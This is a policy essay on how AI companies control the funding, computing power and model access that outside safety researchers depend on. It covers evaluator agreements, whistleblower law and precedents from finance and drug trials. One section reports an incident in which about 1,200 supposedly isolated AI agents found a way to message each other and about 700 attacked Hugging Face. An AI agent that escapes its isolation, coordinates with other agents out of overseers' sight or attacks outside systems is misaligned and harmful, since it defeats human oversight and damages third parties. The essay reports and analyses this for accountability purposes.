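A researcher who leaves an AI company to study it from outside needs money for salaries, computing power for experiments, and access to the company's models and data. Whoever supplies one of these can stop her work by withdrawing it, even if she gets the others from independent sources. The academics in Meta's election project took no money from Meta, but they could use only the data it chose to give them. A professor with a large grant can rent computing power from a cloud provider, but only OpenAI can let her examine its next model.

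Relying on a different organisation for each resource can make a project more fragile. Suppose a foundation pays the salaries, a university supplies the computing power and a developer supplies the model, and each has a 10% chance of pulling out within a year. If these risks are independent, the project has a 27% chance of losing something it needs (1 − 0.9³). A second foundation willing to pay all the salaries would cut the chance of losing that funding from 10% to 1%. A critic can often find a second funder, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

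### Who can withdraw support

The table compares six common arrangements. The entries describe typical terms, and individual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Money | Computing power | Unreleased models and internal data | Who can end the support, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in-house team | Company | Company | Company | Senior managers, within days |
| In-house team with a protected budget | Company, promised in advance | Company, promised in advance | Company | Senior managers, within days unless the promise is binding |
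| Company-funded fellowship | Company, for a fixed term | Usually the company | Company, if it grants any | Company, when the term ends |
| Outside evaluator under contract | Donors or fees | Often the company | Company | Company, when the contract ends |
| Philanthropic institute | Donors | Bought or donated | Usually none | Donors, when a grant ends, often after one to three years |
| Public body | Taxpayers | Public or bought | By agreement with the company, or by legal right | Government, usually at the next budget, and the company if access is voluntary |

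An in-house team has the best access, but it can lose its funding, computing power and data in one reorganisation. A company could protect the team by paying three years of salaries into a trust and signing a contract for the computing power. The contract would also have to list the data the team can use, because managers could otherwise still lock the team out of a database.

### OpenAI's disbanded teams

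In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team something close to a protected budget, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's task was to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left.

Two more OpenAI teams have closed since then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist.

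The computing pledge was weaker than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total. Leike said OpenAI had not kept even that promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman then reaffirmed it as a commitment to spend at least 20% of the company's computing resources on safety measures. That amount would grow with the company's resources, but "safety measures" could include filters and tests that OpenAI needs anyway to sell its products. A pledge that outsiders could check would specify the team, the amount and the dates.

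Later in 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He has a good point about timing, because a tester who arrives at the end can delay a launch but can hardly change how the company trained the model. Outside evaluators also argue that they should be involved earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face break-in by testing a finished model, because it happened much earlier in development.

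Critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. OpenAI could satisfy both sides by placing safety researchers with the model builders from the start, while letting a board committee set the safety team's budget and decide whether to close the team.

The closures are weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to silence anyone. Two of them followed resignations, and a company may sensibly reorganise when a leader leaves. But no safety team at OpenAI can now be very confident that it will last long enough to finish a four-year critical research project.

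In April 2026 OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship, which invites outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company. A fellow who hopes OpenAI will hire her afterward has a reason not to publish anything that might embarrass the company.

### METR's agreements with OpenAI

METR does not take payment from companies for its independent assessments, but it needs their models and records to do them. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the results before publication (METR, 2026). Both sides understood informally that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust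 formal oversight. It had made a similar disclaimer years earlier in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, after some people mistook it for an auditor.

A company's review of an outside report can remove useful evidence without changing the report's conclusions. METR (2025) checked OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model with public parameters. METR mentioned differences between a draft of an OpenAI paper and the published version when describing how OpenAI followed up one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison, so readers lost one way to see whether outside advice had made a difference.

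The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gave outsiders much more access. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, read the private reasoning of OpenAI's agents and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

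OpenAI set the terms of the outside review. It chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had already proposed in public. The review excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans for repairs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, but only OpenAI's covered the whole incident. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did but must rely on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them sooner.

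Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had planned. After a two-day visit, it invited them back twice when they noted gaps in the data, and the number of transcripts they could read rose from about 285 to about 1,300. They took no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's model on the records. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning directly more than 100 times, but OpenAI let them publish only 30 of those quotations, so they paraphrased others. They could say publicly if a redaction hid something important, and they reported no such redactions beyond those noted in the text.

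Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but the prospect of losing future access influenced how they wrote, even though OpenAI was not paying them and had not threatened them. A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its contact for METR.

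### The promise of employee-like access

Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On 12 September 2026, after that pledge, Altman called "employee-like access" a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors. One principle would give the company time to fix problems before an assessor made them public.

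Anthropic acted first, giving METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). The next month METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and some campaigners and politicians responded by calling for new regulation.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first three are known mainly for testing and investigating models, while Goodfire studies how models work internally. Transluce published its terms in the most detail.

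*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce staff six weeks, starting in early December, to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves which staff take part and covers computing costs, but does not pay them. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. If they disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

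Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce found another such model planning a break-in, it could tell the board committee but not the public. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement, which forbid OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is close to the definition of independent critique, but a company can usually find a confidential detail in an unfavourable finding, so much depends on what it may call confidential. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way.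 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Employees can talk freely to Apollo only if OpenAI has approved them in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This could protect secrets, but an employee who wanted to warn Apollo that a test was misleading would have to let OpenAI know, and few would give such a warning after the October dismissals.

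Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This would be a fair defence of a pilot, but a pilot is not what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls the four assessors good choices, but he notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

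METR's work may prove the most valuable. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far and can set its own priorities within the access it has. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. By early December, OpenAI had made four agreements and granted some access, but none of the four assessors appeared to have published findings from inside the company.

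### The auditors promised to the White House

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Koch, Turner and Scorah recount that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the commitments are voluntary. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

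A company that hires its own auditor can replace it with a more agreeable one. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

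The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the payment mattered by itself. Smokestacks are also much easier to remeasure than AI models, and few organisations can audit a frontier developer. But AI companies could copy most of the scheme without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

### How funding influences research

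Technology companies also fund many of the academics who might criticise them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared this funding with the tobacco industry's. From 1954, American tobacco companies paid for research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that work was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and preferred studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. The industry could therefore mislead the public without asking any scientist to falsify a result.

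Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received some. Among those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had. The count rose to 32 of 33 when they included any financial tie, such as an internship or a doctoral fellowship many years earlier.

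These percentages leave out the professors who did not publish enough about their funding, including 16 of the 49 in the ethics group. The share of the ethics group with direct funding would be 39% if none of those 16 had company grants and 71% if all of them did. The ethics group was no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, 48 of 83 of whom (also 58%) had received some. This suggests that companies were funding AI research broadly rather than singling out potential critics.

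Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the four elite universities they studied are not typical and that technology has done people far more good than tobacco. They do not claim that the companies intended to distort research. Litigation produced documents that exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but no comparable documents existed for technology firms. More importantly, the study did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

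Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Some of that gap must come from companies choosing scientists who already agreed with them, but the articles would have misled readers whether or not industry ties changed the scientists' conclusions.

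The closest recent evidence concerns social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), by Joseph Bak-Coleman and others, found that about half of the studies in leading journals had authors with ties to the industry, such as past funding, collaboration or employment. Most of those studies did not disclose the ties. Studies with ties also focused less on the effects of platform design. Companies would want this pattern, but it could arise innocently if researchers who work with platforms get data on users' behaviour and little on design. Disclosure would let readers take the ties into account, but it would not make up for research that was never done.

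### A safe harbour for outside testers

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but the developer can close the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of their models' sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost accounts without warning or appeal. Others feared lawsuits, chose safer subjects or told only a few friends what they had found. Companies ran access programmes for selected researchers, but people with contacts at the company seemed more likely to get in.

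Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that testing. But a researcher trying to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot looks just like a criminal doing the same. To address this, they suggested letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or offering a transparent appeal to anyone whose account the company suspends.

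More than 100 researchers signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against breaking digital locks, largely because it thought the law was not the researchers' main obstacle. In 2025, Longpre and others proposed standard reports for flaws and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security faults, published a safe harbour that its customers can adopt for AI testing.

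Safe harbours are voluntary, and a company that adopts one can drop it later. Adopting one is still among the easiest improvements available, since it costs a developer little and doesn't require revealing secrets. It would protect testers' access to released models but would not provide money, computing power or information about unreleased models.

### Money from outside the companies

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from people with a stake in AI companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to the field. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which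 the company would match. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health research and protecting society from AI's risks. Only part of these sums will go to research on AI, and probably much less to criticism of the donors' companies.

A donor who holds shares in an AI developer has the same conflict of interest as an employee with equity. If a foundation owns $1 billion of a developer's stock and a study it funded lowers the price by 1%, the foundation loses $10 million, which may be more than it paid for the study. Many donors would accept that loss, since they are giving the money away and some of them fear the technology. But researchers who depend on a donor may still hold back criticism because they don't know whether that donor would accept it.

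The terms of a donation affect an institute's independence more than the donor's sincerity does. An institute that receives five years of funding in advance can publish what it likes for most of that time, while one that applies every year has to think about the next application. Money from many employees who decide separately is safer than the same sum from one founder, because no single person can withdraw all of it. But these employees tend to share a view of which dangers matter. They will probably be more willing to fund research on how AI could escape control than research on pay in call centres, so the second subject can be underfunded without anyone suppressing it.

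A public body can make researchers less dependent on the companies that fund them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project, which had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Companies contribute money, but the institute runs the competition for grants. OpenAI could decline to contribute again, but it could not easily punish one researcher by doing so. The companies also want alignment solved, so the fund is a poor test of whether they would pay for research that could lose them customers.

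Public funding does not guarantee access either. The institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so it has to stay on reasonable terms with the developers. The US government also relied partly on donations from Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies when it began a pilot scheme in 2024 to share computing resources with academics.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some outside researchers a right to internal data from the largest online platforms to study serious risks to society. They must apply, be independent of commercial interests, and disclose their funding. A national regulator, not the platform, decides whether they qualify. With such a right, the academics in Meta's election project could have appealed to someone outside the company when it refused them data.

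The AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses access. An appointed expert would not need the developer's goodwill to finish her evaluation or to get the next one. But she would report to the Commission, and professional secrecy rules would limit what she could tell the public.

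## Why these conditions change gradually

Researchers at American AI companies have gained some freedom since 2023, but only in pieces. OpenAI dropped its standard non-disparagement clauses, California passed SB 53, and Anthropic let METR into its internal systems. There is a reasonable argument that these freedoms could hardly arrive any other way. It has five premises:

1. The conditions work only together, so improving one does little until the others catch up.
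2. Legislators act after disasters and then spend years repairing the laws they passed.
3. Employees trust a protection only after they have seen it work for somebody else.
4. A company that loosens its control alone fears losing ground to its rivals.
5. Outside jobs, evaluators and funds take years to build.

### Four conditions at once

Suppose a researcher can criticise her company in public only if her contract allows it, the law protects her, she can afford to lose her job and she has access to the evidence. If each condition holds for half of the potential critics, and the four are independent, about 6% can speak (0.5⁴). If one condition held for everyone, this would rise to 12.5%, and if each of the four held for 90%, it would rise to about 66%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many researchers meet each condition.

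In this example, the first reform adds about six percentage points. If reformers kept perfecting the conditions one at a time, the fourth reform would add fifty. A legislator who checked the results after the first reform might conclude that it had failed and lose interest in the rest.

The arithmetic alone, though, is a reason to change all the conditions at once. It leads to gradual change only because different people control each condition. Companies write the contracts, legislators pass the laws, and neither can give a junior researcher the savings that take ten years to build up.

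The conditions also probably tend to occur together. A senior researcher often has savings, a secure right to stay in the country and good access to data. If the same half of researchers met all four conditions, 50% could speak, and extending just one condition to everyone would not enable anyone else to speak.

Sometimes the public needs only one person to speak. If 20 people know that their company skipped a safety test, and each has a 6% chance of being free to say so, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them can. Perfecting one condition raises that to 93%. If only three people know, the same change raises the chance from 18% to 33%. These figures also assume that each person's freedom to speak is independent of the others', but one strict contract could silence all 20. A single reform may therefore help a lot with problems that many employees know about, but much less with those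 known only to a small team.

### American financial law since Enron

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant at the energy company Enron, warned its chief executive about false accounts. Enron asked its outside lawyers whether it could dismiss her, and they advised that neither Texas nor federal law protected her, as Moberly (2012) recounts in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*. Enron collapsed that December. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave employees of listed companies the legal protection Watkins had lacked. The act also required boards to set up a way to receive anonymous reports about accounting.

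The act worked badly, although legal scholars called it the gold standard. Employees had to complain first to OSHA, the federal agency that inspects workplaces for hazards. By the end of 2011, employees had won 1.8% of the 1,260 cases OSHA decided, and between the 2006 and 2008 financial years they lost 488 in a row. Another 318 cases settled, probably including some of the best claims.

Moberly blames poor administration as well as the narrow readings of the law he found in his 2007 study. OSHA got no new resources for whistleblower cases between 2003 and 2009, and at least a third of its investigators said they had received no training on the act. In 23% of the whistleblower cases that government auditors checked, some of them under other laws, no investigator had formally interviewed the person who complained. This is good evidence for the first premise, because the law was generous but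 OSHA was unable to apply it.

Congress made its main changes to Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after a second disaster, the 2008 financial crisis. Employees at mortgage lenders had reported fraud to their managers before the crisis, with little effect. Dodd-Frank extended the time limit for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint from 90 to 180 days. Until 2005, the Labor Department's judges had dismissed about a third of their Sarbanes-Oxley cases for missing the old limit. Dodd-Frank also covered employees of private subsidiaries, banned forced arbitration and waivers of rights, guaranteed jury trials, and created the SEC's rewards for whistleblowers.

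In 2011 the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which prohibits imposing agreements that obstruct reports to the agency, even if nobody enforces them. The first case came only in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over confidentiality statements it had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *GAO Report Highlights Federal Protections for Whistleblowers* reports 32 cases about obstructing whistleblowers by November 2024, 11 of them in the 2024 fiscal year. The largest penalty was $18 million, which a JPMorgan subsidiary paid over agreements with its clients.

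Enforcement then shrank much faster than it had grown. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* lists whistleblower-rule cases as "notably absent" that year, although the hedge fund Two Sigma paid a penalty in January 2025 partly over its separation agreements. *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller, 2026) reports that the SEC brought only 67 enforcement actions of all kinds in the six months to March 2026, down from 201 a year earlier. Some of the drop may reflect an unusually busy period before the change of president.

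Courts and the SEC have also weakened the rules. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation to people who had reported to the SEC. The National Law Review points out that about 85% of those who had won rewards had first raised the problem inside their company, a stage at which employees now had to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley for protection. *Reforming Dodd-Frank from the Whistleblower's Vantage* argues that at least three later changes to the SEC's rules will undermine the reward programme.

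This history closely fits the premise about disasters, but it is a poor guide to how long AI law must take. Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress already knows how AI companies discourage reports and need not wait for a catastrophe. Legislators can also copy fixes that took years to develop in another industry. Some have acted without a disaster. California passed SB 53 before any AI catastrophe. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), Congress extended whistleblower protection to government contractors through a pilot programme in a 2013 defence act and made the programme permanent in 2016.

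Congress can also repeat old mistakes. Grassley's AI bill bans forced arbitration from the start, which Sarbanes-Oxley did not, but its deadline for complaints is 90 days, the same limit that Congress replaced in Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010.

### Publication rights in drug trials

University researchers run many of the trials that drug companies pay for, and their contracts have often let the company block publication of the results. In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare the thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing versions in a study for Synthroid's manufacturer. She found all four equivalent, but her contract required the company's written consent to publish. The medical journal JAMA accepted her paper, but she withdrew it in January 1995 after the company threatened to sue and the university said it would not defend her. JAMA published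 it in 1997, after the Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute.

In September 2001 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would reject any trial whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Many contracts nevertheless stayed the same. In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Peter Gøtzsche and others found limits on researchers' publication rights in the plans of 40 of 44 Danish trials from 1994–95. Similar limits were just as common in plans from 2004.

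By 2005, American medical schools were firmer with research sponsors. In a survey that Michelle Mello and others published that year, more than 85% of research administrators said they would not let a sponsor revise a paper or decide whether it was published, but half said they would let the sponsor write the first draft.

A right to publish does little if outsiders don't know a trial took place. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding trials in which its antidepressant Paxil had failed to help children. That September the journal editors announced they would publish a new trial only if its sponsor had registered it in a public database before enrolling patients. The requirement took effect in July 2005. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials in the main American database rose by 73%, to 22,714.

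In 2007 Congress went further and required sponsors to post the results of many trials, normally within a year of finishing. The detailed regulations took effect only in 2017. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked compliance in 2020 and found that sponsors had posted 41% of the results on time. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined any.

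The registration rule worked much faster because companies wanted their trials published, and editors could reject papers on unregistered trials without anyone having to sue.

AI conferences could similarly require company authors to state who could have blocked or changed their paper. The conferences would have less influence than the medical editors, because AI companies can publish research on their own websites. The medical rules also mostly protected people like Dong, who worked for a university. They did not give the drug companies' own scientists a general right to publish, so they are a better precedent for outside evaluators than for employees.

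### Learning from other people's cases

Sarbanes-Oxley's early record should have discouraged employees if they trust only protections they have seen work, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed a smaller share of corporate frauds after the act than before it. But in an experiment Moberly describes, financial professionals who were told about the act's protections said they would report fraud far more often than the rest, even when the scenario made retaliation likely. They had not seen the protections work for anyone, though it is easy to say you would report fraud when the case is hypothetical.

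The SEC's reward programme also gives mixed evidence. According to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*, total awards fell from over $255 million in the 2024 financial year to just over $60 million in 2025, but tips rose from about 25,000 to 27,000. The same two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips and about 12,000 of the 2025 tips, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Without them, the rise was larger, from fewer than 11,000 tips to about 15,000.

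People who submitted tips may have been responding to the large awards of earlier years, so tips could fall later. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in that quarter. But one quarter is a short period, and SEC staff had recommended 82 awards during the previous year.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked six organisations with experience of whistleblowing what encourages employees to report. According to its report, *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), some specialists said companies should punish retaliators of any rank quickly and consistently, because rewarding them destroys trust. One said that being blacklisted throughout a profession can harm a whistleblower more than retaliation at work. Both points seem likely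 to matter in AI, where there are few large employers and news of a dismissal spreads quickly.

Telling employees about a right probably helps even before anyone has used it, but a colleague's experience is likely to matter more to someone risking a career. After the October 2026 dismissals, OpenAI would find it harder to convince employees of a new promise, whoever was right about the facts.

### Rivals and outside institutions

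Companies can reasonably fear that some kinds of openness will help their rivals. Suppose a company that published its unfavourable studies would gain $20 million through a better reputation but lose $50 million in sales to rivals that publish nothing. It would keep the studies private. If all its rivals had to publish too, customers would have less reason to switch, and each company might lose only $10 million in sales, for a net gain of $10 million.

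This is an argument for a common rule, which can take effect on a single day, as trial registration did. The fear is much weaker for changes that reveal nothing useful to a competitor, such as publishing a blank exit agreement. Rivalry sometimes even helps. OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access only after Anthropic had.

Outside institutions take time to set up, though not always many years. The SEC paid its first whistleblower award under the Dodd-Frank Act in August 2012, two years after the act passed. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that November, and published tests of five models in May 2024. The government had money ready, and the companies chose to cooperate. A permanent professorship is harder to create quickly, because a university has to find lasting funds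 and persuade someone to turn down a company's salary.

### Fast and slow changes compared

| Change | How long it took | What set the pace | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its standard non-disparagement clauses, 2024 | Six days from the first news report | The company could act by letter, and the publicity was damaging | The promise still stood in 2026, with an exception for mutual clauses |
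| Google gives up Project Maven, 2018 | About two months from the staff letter | Managers only had to let a contract lapse | Google also pledged not to build AI weapons, and dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Journals require trial registration, 2004–05 | Ten months from announcement to deadline | Editors controlled something companies wanted | The rule lasted, and Congress added to it in 2007 |
| Congress repairs Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002–10 | Eight years | Congress acted after a second crisis | The Supreme Court narrowed the new protection in 2018 |
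| SEC acts against silencing clauses, 2011–24 | Four years to the first case, 13 to the busiest year | The agency needed staff and willing leaders | Cases almost disappeared in 2025 |

In each of the quick changes, one person or a small group could make the decision, no new institution was needed, and delay had become embarrassing or expensive. The change at OpenAI was also easy to check, because former employees had their old agreements and could see whether they received a release from them.

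How long a change lasted seems to have depended more on who could undo it. OpenAI's former employees hold written releases that the company would struggle to withdraw, but its promise about future exit agreements is only a policy, which it could change. Google's managers could make their weapons pledge quickly, and could also reverse it, because the decision was theirs. The journals' rule was harder to undo because many editors applied it separately and Congress later required registration by law.

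Researchers can lose freedoms suddenly because a manager who can grant a freedom without anyone else's approval can usually also remove it. DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on papers without needing anyone's permission, and OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team less than a year after promising it four years of computing power. Reformers who win a quick concession should therefore try to turn it into a contract or a law while the company is still under pressure.

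### If AI develops faster than the law

The SEC's busiest year of cases against silencing clauses came 23 years after Watkins's warning. AI researchers may not have that long if, as *Pacing the Frontier* suggests, their employers are close to automating AI research. If Congress passed a weak law in 2027 and AI systems took over most of that research in 2028, fixing the law in 2035 might be too late for the people who could have warned about the transition.

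This is a serious objection to waiting for evidence that each reform works before starting the next, but a weaker one to making the easy changes immediately and starting the slow ones at the same time.

Acting early also has risks. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, warns that AI changes so quickly that premature rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious danger. It treats SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. Timing is less of a dilemma for whistleblower protection than for most AI rules, because legislators can protect the people who may notice a danger first without predicting which danger will turn out to be real. Those people's reports can then inform later rules.

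Companies could act within weeks, without any new institution. They could publish their exit agreements, release former employees from the remaining non-disparagement clauses, and write down what staff may tell evaluators.

Officials could use powers they already have. In September 2026, about nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned, New York's attorney general was inviting AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an existing whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Other states could do the same. The SEC could also enforce its existing rule against silencing clauses at AI companies, though its recent record makes this less likely.

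Congress would take longer, but it can start from Senator Chuck Grassley's bill. Grassley's office says 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. If the bill lapses, its sponsors could immediately reintroduce it with three changes that Sayidali and colleagues recommend. The new version would ban silencing agreements even before anyone breaks one, cover unpaid outside testers, and name the seizure of equity as retaliation.

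*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a more ambitious proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help people whose warnings are too uncertain to count as a "substantial and specific danger", but judges have little experience of applying such a test. Congress could first pilot it for three years, with confidential reports to one trained office, and then decide whether to keep it.

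Universities and donors should start now because their part takes the longest. A donor who commits five years of salaries in early 2027 might have an experienced team by 2028. If donors wait for Congress to finish, there may be no team ready to hire the next researcher who resigns.
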